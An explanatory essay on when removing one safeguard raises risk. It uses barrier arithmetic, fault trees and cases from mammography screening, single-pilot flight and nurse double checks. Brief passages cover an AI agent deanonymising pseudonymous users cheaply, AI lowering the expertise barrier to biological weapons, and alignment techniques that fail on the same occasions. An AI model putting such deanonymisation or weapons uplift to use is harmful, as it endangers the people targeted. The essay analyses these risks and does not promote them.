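# When Removing One Safeguard Raises Risk, and When It Does Not

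## The argument from a removed barrier

The argument from a removed barrier is a common way of reasoning about the dangers of new technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). It has three steps. First, something now limits a harm, such as the skill an attacker needs or the money an operation costs. Second, AI removes or greatly weakens that limit. Third, the harm will therefore increase. Writers have applied the argument to biological weapons, fraud, privacy and dictatorship. It also appears outside AI, for example when a hospital considers dropping the second signature on a drug dose.

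The argument is sometimes sound, but both premises can be true while the harm stays the same or even falls. Whether harm rises also depends on what other barriers were in place and what people did after the removal, which neither premise covers.

### Effort, cost, expertise and staff

Effort is one of four barriers that come up often in writing about AI. People who post online under a pseudonym have long relied on it, since working out who they are took hours of skilled searching. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave the job to an AI agent, a language model that searches the web and chooses its own next steps. The agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile. They conclude that the "practical obscurity" of pseudonymous users no longer holds, though they add that their test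 profiles were much easier to identify than most.

When the removed barrier is cost, the argument usually concerns forgery and fraud. Faking a convincing video once took an editor or a voice actor, but now a typed prompt is often enough. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) calls this a "cost collapse" that enlarges the pool of capable adversaries and shortens the time between intent and execution.

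In the best-known case, biological weapons, the barrier is expertise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets out all three steps of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that making such a weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise, and that "a genius in everyone's pocket could remove that barrier". He therefore sees a serious risk that, among millions of people over a few years, someone will carry out a major attack.

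The last of the four is the need for human staff. Amodei observes that autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. An autocracy that ran on AI would not have those limits. The same reasoning applies to coups, because a plotter needs willing troops.

### A comparison between two worlds

Risk means the expected amount of harm over a stated period. In the simplest case, it is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists this as one of five common technical senses of the word and traces its use in risk analysis to a 1975 study of reactor safety. It is now the standard sense in many disciplines. A house with a 2 per cent chance of burglary each year, and a loss of $5,000 if it happens, carries a risk of $100 a year. A one-in-100,000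 yearly chance of an event that kills a million people carries a risk of ten deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. This definition gives each situation a single number, so two situations can be compared, though some philosophers object that an expected value leaves out part of what matters in a risk.

The argument from a removed barrier needs such a comparison. "The harm will increase" means that expected harm is greater in a world without the barrier than in a world that has it and is otherwise the same at the outset. The total for the world without the barrier includes the effects of whatever people do because it is gone. Evidence that the barrier existed, or even that it turned people away, describes only the world with the barrier and does not show what else would have stopped them.

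Economists have faced the same problem when advising on reform. In lecture slides on growth policy, Dani Rodrik imagines an economy with many distortions, meaning gaps between what an activity is worth to the people who engage in it and what it is worth to society. If the government removes just one distortion, the direct effect is good, but the sum of the indirect effects may be good or bad. When a safeguard is removed, the direct effect is harmful, or at best nil, and the indirect effects can also be good or bad.

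Nobody can observe the same world both with and without a barrier. Comparing outcomes before and after its removal is a poor substitute, because other things change too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, notes that a rise in observed cyberattacks could reflect attackers' use of AI or simply better detection. Stronger evidence comes from a natural experiment, in which a change made for other reasons lets researchers compare outcomes with and without it. Suppose a manufacturer ships one bad batch of locks, and chance alone decides which houses in a town get them. The burglary figures for the two groups of houses then come close to showing what happens with and without good locks. For single tasks, researchers can also run a laboratory trial, giving some novices an AI system and others only the internet.

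### Barriers that somebody built, and barriers that nobody did

A safeguard, or barrier, is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe, whether or not anybody designed it to do so. Bengio and colleagues use "safeguard" more narrowly, for a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The wider sense fits the argument better because it includes incidental barriers, such as effort, cost, scarce skill and the need for many helpers.

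The legal scholar Harry Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, made much the same distinction. A fence is an explicit constraint, which a landowner puts up to keep people out, while the labour of gathering and comparing large amounts of scattered information is a latent one. Nobody designed it, but society has relied on it to protect anonymity much as it relies on law. Surden worried about latent constraints because a new technology can remove them suddenly, and because policymakers tend to notice the interest at stake only after it has begun to erode. A designed safeguard usually has an owner who will hear about it when it fails, but nobody is responsible for a latent constraint such as the price of an investigator's time.

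Incidental barriers also block many things that nobody wants blocked. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Levels of Friction* (2025) that applying for jobs used to be annoying enough that most people sent far fewer applications than was wise, but the annoyance also kept the number low enough for employers to read them. He calls this kind of friction "load bearing". In software hiring, AI-written applications have now overwhelmed the public portals. William Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, gives an example of a barrier whose loss is mostly a gain. Machine translation lowers the language barriers that shut citizens out of public debate.

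A barrier's average effect is different from its effect at the margin. A two-metre garden wall keeps out nearly everyone who would otherwise wander through, but taking ten centimetres off the top lets in almost nobody new. The effect of lowering a barrier by a given amount depends on its starting height and on what else stands in the way. Arguments about AI are nearly always about a reduction from the present height. Bengio and colleagues note, for instance, that getting persuasive content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Where that is so, a tool that writes propaganda for free removes only the smaller part of the total cost, however much the price of writing may have mattered in the past.

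Conversely, a barrier that has stopped very few people, because few ever tried to get past it, may still be the only thing stopping the next person who tries.

### Four questions about a broken lock

Suppose the lock on the back door of a house breaks. Whether the risk of burglary goes up depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Was the lock the binding constraint?
2. Does something else do the same work, independently of the lock?
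3. Do people adjust their care?
4. Do they change route?

A binding constraint is the barrier that currently limits an outcome, so easing it changes the outcome while easing other barriers does not. In development economics, Rodrik argues in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* that not all constraints bind equally and that reformers should find the most serious ones before prescribing anything. Suppose the lock on a back door fails. If the kitchen window next to the door has been open all summer, the lock was not binding, and its failure adds little or no risk. If every other way in is shut and somebody tries the handle most nights, the lock was binding. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that members were adapting to AI tools and using them, but found little evidence that the tools were making a significant difference. One barrier may have eased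 while others still held, or the tools may not yet have been very good.

A safeguard is redundant if others would do its work in its absence. If the house also has an alarm, and the alarm would stop everybody the lock stops, the lock is redundant. The alarm has to work on the occasions when the lock does not. An owner who rushes out in the morning may forget both to lock up and to set the alarm, and then the house has less protection than the number of devices suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, but the chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because the same fire or maintenance mistake can disable them all. A fence and a law against trespass, Surden's example of two constraints working in parallel, are less likely to fail together, because a ladder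 gets an intruder over the fence but leaves the law in force.

An owner who knows the lock is broken may also take precautions, such as wedging a chair under the handle or asking a neighbour to watch the house. This is an example of compensating behaviour, in which people or institutions become more or less careful because a safeguard has changed. The precautions may cancel some or all of the added risk, and in principle they could leave the house safer than before. But an owner who doesn't know the lock is broken won't take them.

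Strengthening one barrier may also lead people to neglect others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers learned from the sinking of the Titanic that improving the early barriers is not much help if it leads to neglect of the later ones, which in that case were the lifeboats. In the AI debate, the hope is usually that defenders will respond with the same tools as attackers. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), which draws on interviews with specialists in areas such as scams, child safety and violent extremism, partly supports that hope. AI strengthened both sides, but in most of the areas the speed and volume of possible harm far outpaced existing protections.

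Burglars also adjust. Substitution means reaching the same end by another route, place or tool when the ease of one route changes. A burglar who used to climb in through the window will now walk in through the back door, so police will record more back-door entries but the same number of burglaries. Or he may come to this house instead of the one he had planned to rob, which raises this owner's risk but not the street's. Measuring the broken lock's effect on burglary therefore requires counting burglaries by every route along the whole street. Counting AI misuse can lead to the same mistake. When a forger switches from photo-editing software to an image generator, the number of AI forgeries rises, but the total number of forgeries may not.

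Invented figures show how the answers combine for the same broken lock. The house began with a 2 per cent yearly chance of burglary and a risk of $100 a year. If nobody did anything about the broken lock, the chance would rise to 5 per cent and the risk to $250. An owner who noticed and took precautions might bring the chance back to 3 per cent, for a risk of $150. If the kitchen window had been open all along, the risk might have stayed at $100.

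### The opposite error

Removing a barrier lets in some people it used to stop, unless the remaining barriers stop all of them. Many replies to the argument make the opposite mistake and infer that nothing has changed because other barriers still stand. Suppose a house has one broken lock but still has an alarm, a dog and three sound locks. If the alarm fails one night in ten and the dog is deaf, the broken lock may have been what kept a burglar out on some of those nights.

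In 2023, Amodei recalls, sceptics in the debate about biological weapons said that all the necessary information was already on Google and that language models added nothing to it. He replies that certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how were never on Google. Bengio and colleagues report a more careful argument from some experts, who say that acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures still pose significant challenges for novices. These obstacles are a good reason to expect a novice with a chatbot to fail, but a much weaker reason to think that the novice's chances are unchanged. If the chance of success rises from one in a million to three in a million, the novice will still almost certainly fail, but the risk has tripled.

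The barriers that remain can also be weaker than they appear. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests, but Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

An owner whose lock broke a month ago also learns little about the risk from having had no burglary since. If the yearly chance of a burglary is 2 per cent, the probability of a month without one is about 99.8 per cent. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, that probability is about 99.6 per cent. A month without a burglary was almost certain either way, so it is very weak evidence about which yearly figure is right.

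## How much one barrier matters: the arithmetic

The harm from removing one barrier depends on whether the barriers work independently or stop the same attempts. Suppose there are four barriers and each stops 90 per cent of attempts. If they work independently, together they let through one attempt in ten thousand, and removing one may multiply the harm by ten. If they all stop the same attempts, they let through one in ten, and removing one leaves the harm unchanged. The arithmetic changes again when the barriers are shortages, such as a lack of skill or materials, and an attacker needs some of each.

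### Independent barriers

Call the share of attempts that get past a barrier its pass rate. Two barriers are independent if people who get past one are neither more nor less likely than anyone else to get past the other. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts to cause some harm, and four independent barriers each have a pass rate of 10 per cent. Then 1,000 attempts get past the first barrier, 100 of those get past the second, 10 get past the third and 1 gets past the fourth. With N attempts and pass rates p₁ to p₄:

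expected harms = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ = 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

Without the fourth barrier the last factor drops out, and the expected number is ten. The risk multiplier, which is the risk without a safeguard divided by the risk with it, is therefore 10. Writing out the division shows where that number comes from:

(N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃) ÷ (N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄) = 1 ÷ p₄

Removing a barrier multiplies the risk by 1 divided by that barrier's pass rate, because the number of attempts and the other three pass rates cancel. This holds however many barriers remain.

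| Barriers at the start | Expected harms with all of them | Expected harms with one gone | Risk multiplier | Extra harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 900 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 |

The other barriers keep the risk low, but they do not shrink the ratio. Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on the harm. An extra 0.09 expected pandemics would be a disaster, while the same increase in burglaries would hardly justify a new lock.

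The stronger a barrier is, the more its loss multiplies the risk. Losing one that lets through one attempt in a thousand multiplies the risk by 1,000, while losing one that lets through 80 per cent of attempts multiplies it by only 1.25. When a barrier weakens but remains in place, the multiplier is its new pass rate divided by its old one. A rise in the pass rate from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the risk, while a rise from 80 to 90 per cent increases it by an eighth.

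Engineers call the stacking of barriers "defence in depth". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that in AI security "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It starts with the same product of pass rates, which needs correcting wherever the barriers are not independent.

Economists use this multiplication to model work that a single mistake can ruin. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a series of tasks that must all succeed for the product to have its full value, and defined a worker's skill as the probability of completing a task successfully. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold weather made one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunction. An attack that takes four steps, each of which the attacker gets right one time in ten, has the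 same structure. If an AI system performs one step flawlessly, the chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

That tenfold rise assumes that the attacker does the other three steps no better than before. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, drop this assumption. In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on each of the others, and automating one task changes the return to automating the next. If the time saved raised the attacker's success rate on each of the three remaining steps from 10 to 12 per cent, 10,000 attempts would produce about 17 harms instead of ten.

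### Overlapping barriers

Now suppose that each of the four barriers still lets through 10 per cent of 10,000 people, but that the same 1,000 people get past all four, perhaps because an insider helps them. The expected number of harms is 1,000 with either four barriers or three, so the risk multiplier is 1.

An inspector who tested each barrier separately would measure a pass rate of 10 per cent here, just as in the independent case, and could not tell a system that allows one harm from a system that allows a thousand. A multiplier of 1 is also poor evidence of safety. Removing a barrier adds no risk here because each of the four blocked everything that the four blocked together, so the risk was already a thousand times the product of the pass rates.

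In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare the two cases for alignment techniques (methods of keeping AI systems from causing harm). They imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.0000000001. If the techniques always fail on the same occasions, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten add nothing. They compare seven real techniques and tentatively conclude that many share the same weaknesses, though to varying degrees. They also argue that research should often favour a technique that fails differently over one that fails less. The 1,000 people with a friend on the inside illustrate this. A fifth barrier that stopped half of them at random would prevent 500 harms, while one that stopped only people without such a friend would prevent none.

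One formula covers both cases. The harm without a barrier comes from everybody who would get past all the others, and the harm with it comes from those among them who would get past this one too. So:

risk multiplier = 1 ÷ (this barrier's pass rate among people who would get past all the others)

If the barriers are independent, the pass rate in that group is the same as in the whole population, which is 10 per cent in the example. If they overlap completely, the group's rate is 100 per cent.

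Most real cases probably lie between these two, and even a small overlap in who can pass each barrier can greatly reduce the multiplier. Suppose ten of the 10,000 people can get past anything, and the other 9,990 face four independent barriers with pass rates just under 10 per cent, so that each barrier still lets through 1,000 people in all. The expected number of harms is then about 11 with four barriers and about 20 with three. The ten experts reduce the multiplier from 10 to 1.8, but they also make the starting level eleven times higher.

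Dependence can also raise the multiplier. A burglar slight enough to climb through a small window may be too weak to force the inner door. If only 1 per cent of the people who get past the other barriers can force the door, removing the door multiplies the risk by 100, even if 10 per cent of the general population could force it.

Advice about layers does not always distinguish these properties. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "independent and overlapping layers" of defence, so that if one fails, others will still work. This requires layers that guard against the same threat but fail on different occasions. Overlap is harmful when the layers fail on the same occasions, which can easily happen by accident. For example, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test of 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote to one specification. The programs had substantial failures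 in common.

### Bottlenecks

Pass rates describe how many people a barrier turns away, whereas scarcity limits how much a person or group can do. A criminal group with enough skilled labour for five operations a year, enough materials for three and enough money for eight can carry out only three, because the scarcest input sets the limit. If an AI system gives the group enough skill for fifty operations, it can still carry out only three.

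Agricultural scientists know this as Liebig's law of the minimum. Carl Sprengel developed it in 1840, and Justus von Liebig later popularised it. It originally described how crops grew better when given more of the scarcest nutrient, but not when given more of a plentiful one.

Suppose the group later finds a new supplier and has materials for twenty operations. Money now sets the limit, and output rises to eight. Had the group's skill stayed at five, the same supplier would have raised output only to five. With money at eight throughout, the possibilities are:

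| | Materials for 3 | Materials for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill for 5 | 3 operations | 5 operations |
| Skill for 50 | 3 operations | 8 operations |

An evaluator who measured the effect of the extra skill when it arrived would have correctly reported that it made no difference. It made a difference only once somebody eased another constraint, perhaps years later. Removing a barrier can therefore be harmless at first and become harmful later, even if nothing further changes about that barrier.

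Responsibility is also hard to assign because the effect of each change depends on which came first. If skill rises first, it adds no operations and the materials then add five. If the materials come first, they add two and skill then adds three, for the same total. When barriers are independent, removing one with a pass rate of 10 per cent multiplies the risk by ten whether it goes first or last.

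### Inputs that can partly replace one another

A strict minimum is an extreme case. A group that is short of materials may have the skill to make them, and a group that is short of skill may have the money to hire it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which expresses how easily one input can take the place of another. A common formula keeps σ the same at every level of the inputs, and so has the name constant elasticity of substitution:

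output = (w₁X₁^r + w₂X₂^r + w₃X₃^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here the X's are the amounts of the inputs and the w's are their weights, which add up to 1. As σ approaches 0, output approaches the smallest input, as in the bottleneck case. At σ = 1, the formula becomes a product of powers of the inputs, so a tenfold increase in one input multiplies output by a fixed amount whatever the levels of the others, as with independent barriers. When σ is very large, inputs can replace each other. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses a σ of 5 as its example of technology that easily replaces human skill.

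The criminal group is an intermediate case. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, inputs of 5, 3 and 8 give an output of about 4.6. Raising skill from 5 to 50 increases output to 6.3, a gain of 38 per cent, and even unlimited skill would increase it only to 6.5. If the group has materials for twenty, the same rise in skill takes output from 8 to 15.4, a gain of 92 per cent. Extra skill therefore raises output somewhat even while materials are short, but much more once that shortage has eased.

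In the economics of automation, the tasks that hold back total output are "weak links". Charles Jones had earlier used the idea in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply it to AI by asking how much national output would grow if machines performed some set of tasks with infinite productivity. When σ is below 1, the exponent r is negative, so an input that grows without limit contributes nothing to the sum in the formula. What remains of the sum is 1 − s, where s is the share of total cost that used to go to that input. Output therefore grows by the factor

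(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output. At σ = 0.5, making everything software does infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of making half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of output, infinitely productive. Total output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50 per cent at σ = 0.5. It would more than triple at σ = 0.75, and at σ = 1 it would have no limit.

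Nearly everything depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 partly from a survey of many earlier estimates and partly from the history of computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, as one would expect if other inputs are hard to replace. This is decent evidence about American business, but hardly any about how easily a forger or a terrorist can make up for missing skill with money. Anyone who uses the weak-link argument to show that AI will add little to some danger therefore needs a separate estimate of σ for that danger.

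Weak links also make the last removals matter more than the early ones. If machines performed 95 per cent of tasks with infinite productivity and people kept the other 5 per cent, output would eventually rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Automating the remaining 5 per cent would remove this limit. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only when the last weak links are automated. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their model with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

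An attacker has to overcome every weak link to build something, but may need to break only one to destroy something. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, and gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system.

### Fault trees

Real systems mix these patterns, and reliability engineers map them with fault trees. The unwanted outcome, called the top event, sits at the top of the tree. The basic events that can cause it, such as the failure of a single part, sit below. An AND gate means all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

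Suppose a burglar tries a house with an alarm, a kitchen window and a lock on the back door. He gets away with it if the alarm fails and either the lock fails or the window is open. A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, which here is the burglar getting away with it. The software company PTC's manual page *Fussell-Vesely Importance* explains that a cut set is minimal if removing any one event would stop it from being a cut set. This house has two minimal cut sets, and both include the alarm failing. The other event is the lock failing in one and the window being open in the other.

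Suppose the lock fails on 10 per cent of attempts, the window is open on 5 per cent and the alarm fails on 2 per cent, all independently. The burglar then has a 14.5 per cent chance of getting in (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) and a 0.29 per cent chance of getting in without the alarm sounding (0.145 × 0.02).

| Safeguard | Chance of failure | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2% | 0.145 | 50 |
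| Lock | 10% | 0.019 | 6.9 |
| Shut window | 5% | 0.018 | 6.9 |

Birnbaum importance, named after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the probability of the top event given that a component has failed, minus the probability given that it works. Rausand shows in the lecture slides *Component Importance* that this equals the probability that the other components are in a state where this one decides the outcome. The lock decides the outcome when the window is shut and the alarm has failed, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, regardless of the lock's own failure rate.

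Engineers call the risk multiplier "risk achievement worth". Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, to identify which features of a plant most need to be kept reliable. They paired it with risk reduction worth, which helps in choosing features to improve. Rausand recommends risk achievement worth for judging features removed from a system. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* allows analysts to express it as a ratio or a difference, so two reports on the same missing part can give very different impressions.

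For any independent barrier that every attempt must get past, the figure is 1 divided by the barrier's failure rate. The alarm fails 2 per cent of the time, so its figure is 50. The lock's figure is 6.9 rather than 10 because some burglars would have used the window anyway. If the window were open all summer, the lock's figure would fall to 1, while the alarm's would stay at 50.

These figures can mislead when the components are dependent. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's original definition does not work for common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. An analyst who treats the four fully overlapping barriers as independent will calculate a risk achievement worth of 10 for each, when the true figure is 1.

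Scores for single components can also hide the importance of a group. Removing any one of the overlapping barriers changes nothing, but removing all four raises the expected harms from 1,000 to 10,000. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that reactor parts that are insignificant individually may be significant together. It also considered the choice of measures "somewhat arbitrary". One scheme rated a part as highly significant if its risk achievement worth exceeded 100, or if it exceeded 2 and a second measure was also high enough. Other schemes used different thresholds.

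### What the calculations assume about behaviour

Minimal cut sets contain only the routes to failure that an analyst has thought of. The tree above, for example, omits a burglar who comes in through the roof. Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth, as engineers usually calculate it, both hold the reliability of every other component constant. Neither accounts for an owner who buys a dog after the lock breaks, or for additional burglars who come because they hear the lock is broken.

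Fault trees for nuclear plants include human actions, such as an operator failing to follow a procedure, but only as events with fixed probabilities. The NRC glossary excludes malevolent behaviour from its definition of human error. Fixed probabilities are reasonable for a pump, but not for a burglar, who looks for the most promising minimal cut set and chooses his route based on which safeguards are missing.

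The economic models allow for more adjustment, but only on the producer's side. Firms move capital and labour between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model, and workers move their time between tasks in Gans and Goldfarb's. Neither model includes an opponent who tries to stop the work.

With independent barriers it is easy to add behaviour to the calculation:

risk multiplier = (change in the number of attempts) × (1 ÷ pass rate of the lost barrier) × (change in the other pass rates)

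Each change multiplies the expected harms by a factor, and a factor of 1 means no change. In the example with four barriers, removing one raises the expected harms from one to ten if nobody reacts. If news of the gap doubles the number of attempts, the expected harms rise to 20. If defenders then tighten one of the remaining barriers so that it lets through 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the expected harms fall to two.

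## Second checks: when a redundant person or layer can go

A second check's record cannot show whether it is redundant. A second reader who spots a hundred problems a year adds nothing if the first reader spots the same hundred, while one who spots only two may be essential if the first reader misses them. The surest way to find out is to remove the second check in randomly chosen cases and count the problems that get through. The best test of this kind comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden.

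### Mammograms read once instead of twice

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) because one may see a tumour that the other misses. Breast radiologists are scarce, so many programmes would like to drop the second reading if that were safe. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a way to drop most second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

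*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the second arrangement worked. An AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or less, and two read each of the 7.2 per cent that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were supposed to look at these marks only after reading the images themselves. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in this group, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the group with double reading.

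Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with fewer readings. They found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the comparison group. False alarms were almost equal, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the comparison group.

Screening can find more cancers without being better, since some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women over two years with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, so the risk multiplier for switching to AI support is 0.88. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as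 a 12 per cent reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial does show that AI support is unlikely to be much worse than double reading, since the top of the interval is just below the 20 per cent increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept.

No group in the trial had a single radiologist working without AI, so the trial does not show whether the programme could have dropped the second reader. The software took over part of the second reader's job and directed the remaining second readings to the women most likely to have cancer. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to simply replacing the second radiologist with AI. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers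 as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09. This is good evidence that AI can do the second reader's work, but it does not show that the work was unnecessary.

A replacement that is better on average can still be worse at some part of the job, and a programme that tracked only the total would miss this. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while double reading found 40. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. The trial also used one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

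### The second pilot's other jobs

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a similar saving on long flights. One pilot would fly the cruise alone for two hours or more while the other slept, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots. The autopilot does most of the flying then, so the second pilot can seem redundant. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

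The second pilot has several jobs, and the autopilot duplicates only one of them. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined what can go wrong in cruise and what the second pilot contributes in each case. The second pilot shares the radio work and cross-checks decisions, and the researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully take over the cross-checking. The second pilot also notices when a colleague falls ill, which took 90 seconds on average in one simulation study. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are less reliable at this, especially when a pilot is confused rather than unconscious. A pilot flying alone may also need the toilet, since healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits and the planned solo stretches last from 120 to 150 minutes.

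People often prevent things their job descriptions don't mention, as when a soldier refuses an unlawful order. Anyone who judges a machine only by whether it can do the listed duties will tend to conclude that the person is redundant.

A sleeping pilot could return to duty in an emergency, but people think poorly for a while after waking. Rutten and colleagues cite research in which this lasted up to 35 minutes, and during that time the pilot provides little real backup. Simulator results were mixed. In one experiment, which involved few pilots, crews handled an engine fire as well during a solo stretch as at other times. In another, a pilot who was alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the mistake until the colleague returned.

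None of this proves that flying with one pilot awake would cause more accidents. Pilots already do it for short periods, since the rules allow one of them to nap for up to 45 minutes. EASA's finding is that the people who want to remove the safeguard must show that safety would not suffer, and so far they haven't. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems that are supposed to compensate. A trial like MASAI could not provide that evidence. MASAI could compare its two groups because about 90 interval cancers occurred in each, but airliners crash so rarely that a trial would need an enormous number of flights.

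EASA's approach is to install the new cockpit technology while two pilots are still flying and collect data on how well it performs. This is slow, but it shows how much the two safeguards overlap before anyone removes one.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The practice is decades old, but there is little evidence for it. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies. Only one of the three good-quality studies showed fewer errors with double checks, and none of the 13 looked at harm to patients.

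*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomised trial, has since measured what the second nurse adds. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave simulated doses containing planted errors. Each nurse worked partly alone and partly in a pair whose members were meant to check separately. The table compares the share of errors they caught with the share that pairs would have caught if one nurse's misses were independent of the other's.

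| | One nurse | Two nurses, if independent | Two nurses, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

The middle column comes from multiplying the miss rates. If one nurse misses 33.7 per cent of errors, two independent nurses would both miss 33.7 per cent of 33.7 per cent, or 11.4 per cent. The pairs actually missed 22.3 per cent. Removing the second nurse would therefore multiply missed errors by about 1.5, rather than by 3 as it would if the nurses were independent.

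The average hides a large difference by experience. Pairs of experienced nurses came close to the independent figure, but pairs of early-career nurses did no better than one such nurse alone, and perhaps worse, though that gap could be due to chance. Social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when somebody else shares the task, explains part of this. Early-career nurses detected 26 per cent more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Some errors may also be hard for anyone to see, which would lower the result for pairs even if both nurses tried their best.

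Checks on real wards are probably less independent than those in the trial, where the researchers set up the procedure. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, collected policies from 94 English hospital trusts and found that most neither emphasised nor explained the need for independence. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a check can be recorded as complete even if one nurse merely confirmed what the other had just said.

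Comparing hospitals that already have different rules does not settle whether a second check can go. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units for newborns, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. Yet units that double-checked nothing did not differ reliably from those that double-checked everything. If the checks explained the results, units with none should have done worst. More likely, the units differed in other ways, such as how carefully they recorded mistakes.

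Double checks also take time, about five extra minutes for each set of medicines in the simulation, and on a ward this could harm patients by delaying an urgent drug. A study listed in the trial registry ISRCTN (2026) will reduce routine double checks in six clinical services of the English health service and compare errors before and after. It runs until April 2028 and aims to find out whether a full randomised trial is feasible. For now, the case for keeping the second nurse is fairly good where both nurses are experienced and check separately, and weak elsewhere.

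### Removing a driver and replacing one

Whether robotaxis increase crashes depends on how well their software drives. An attentive human driver prevents crashes, and a robotaxi company removes that safeguard but replaces it with software. Anyone who predicted more crashes only because the driver was removed would have been wrong.

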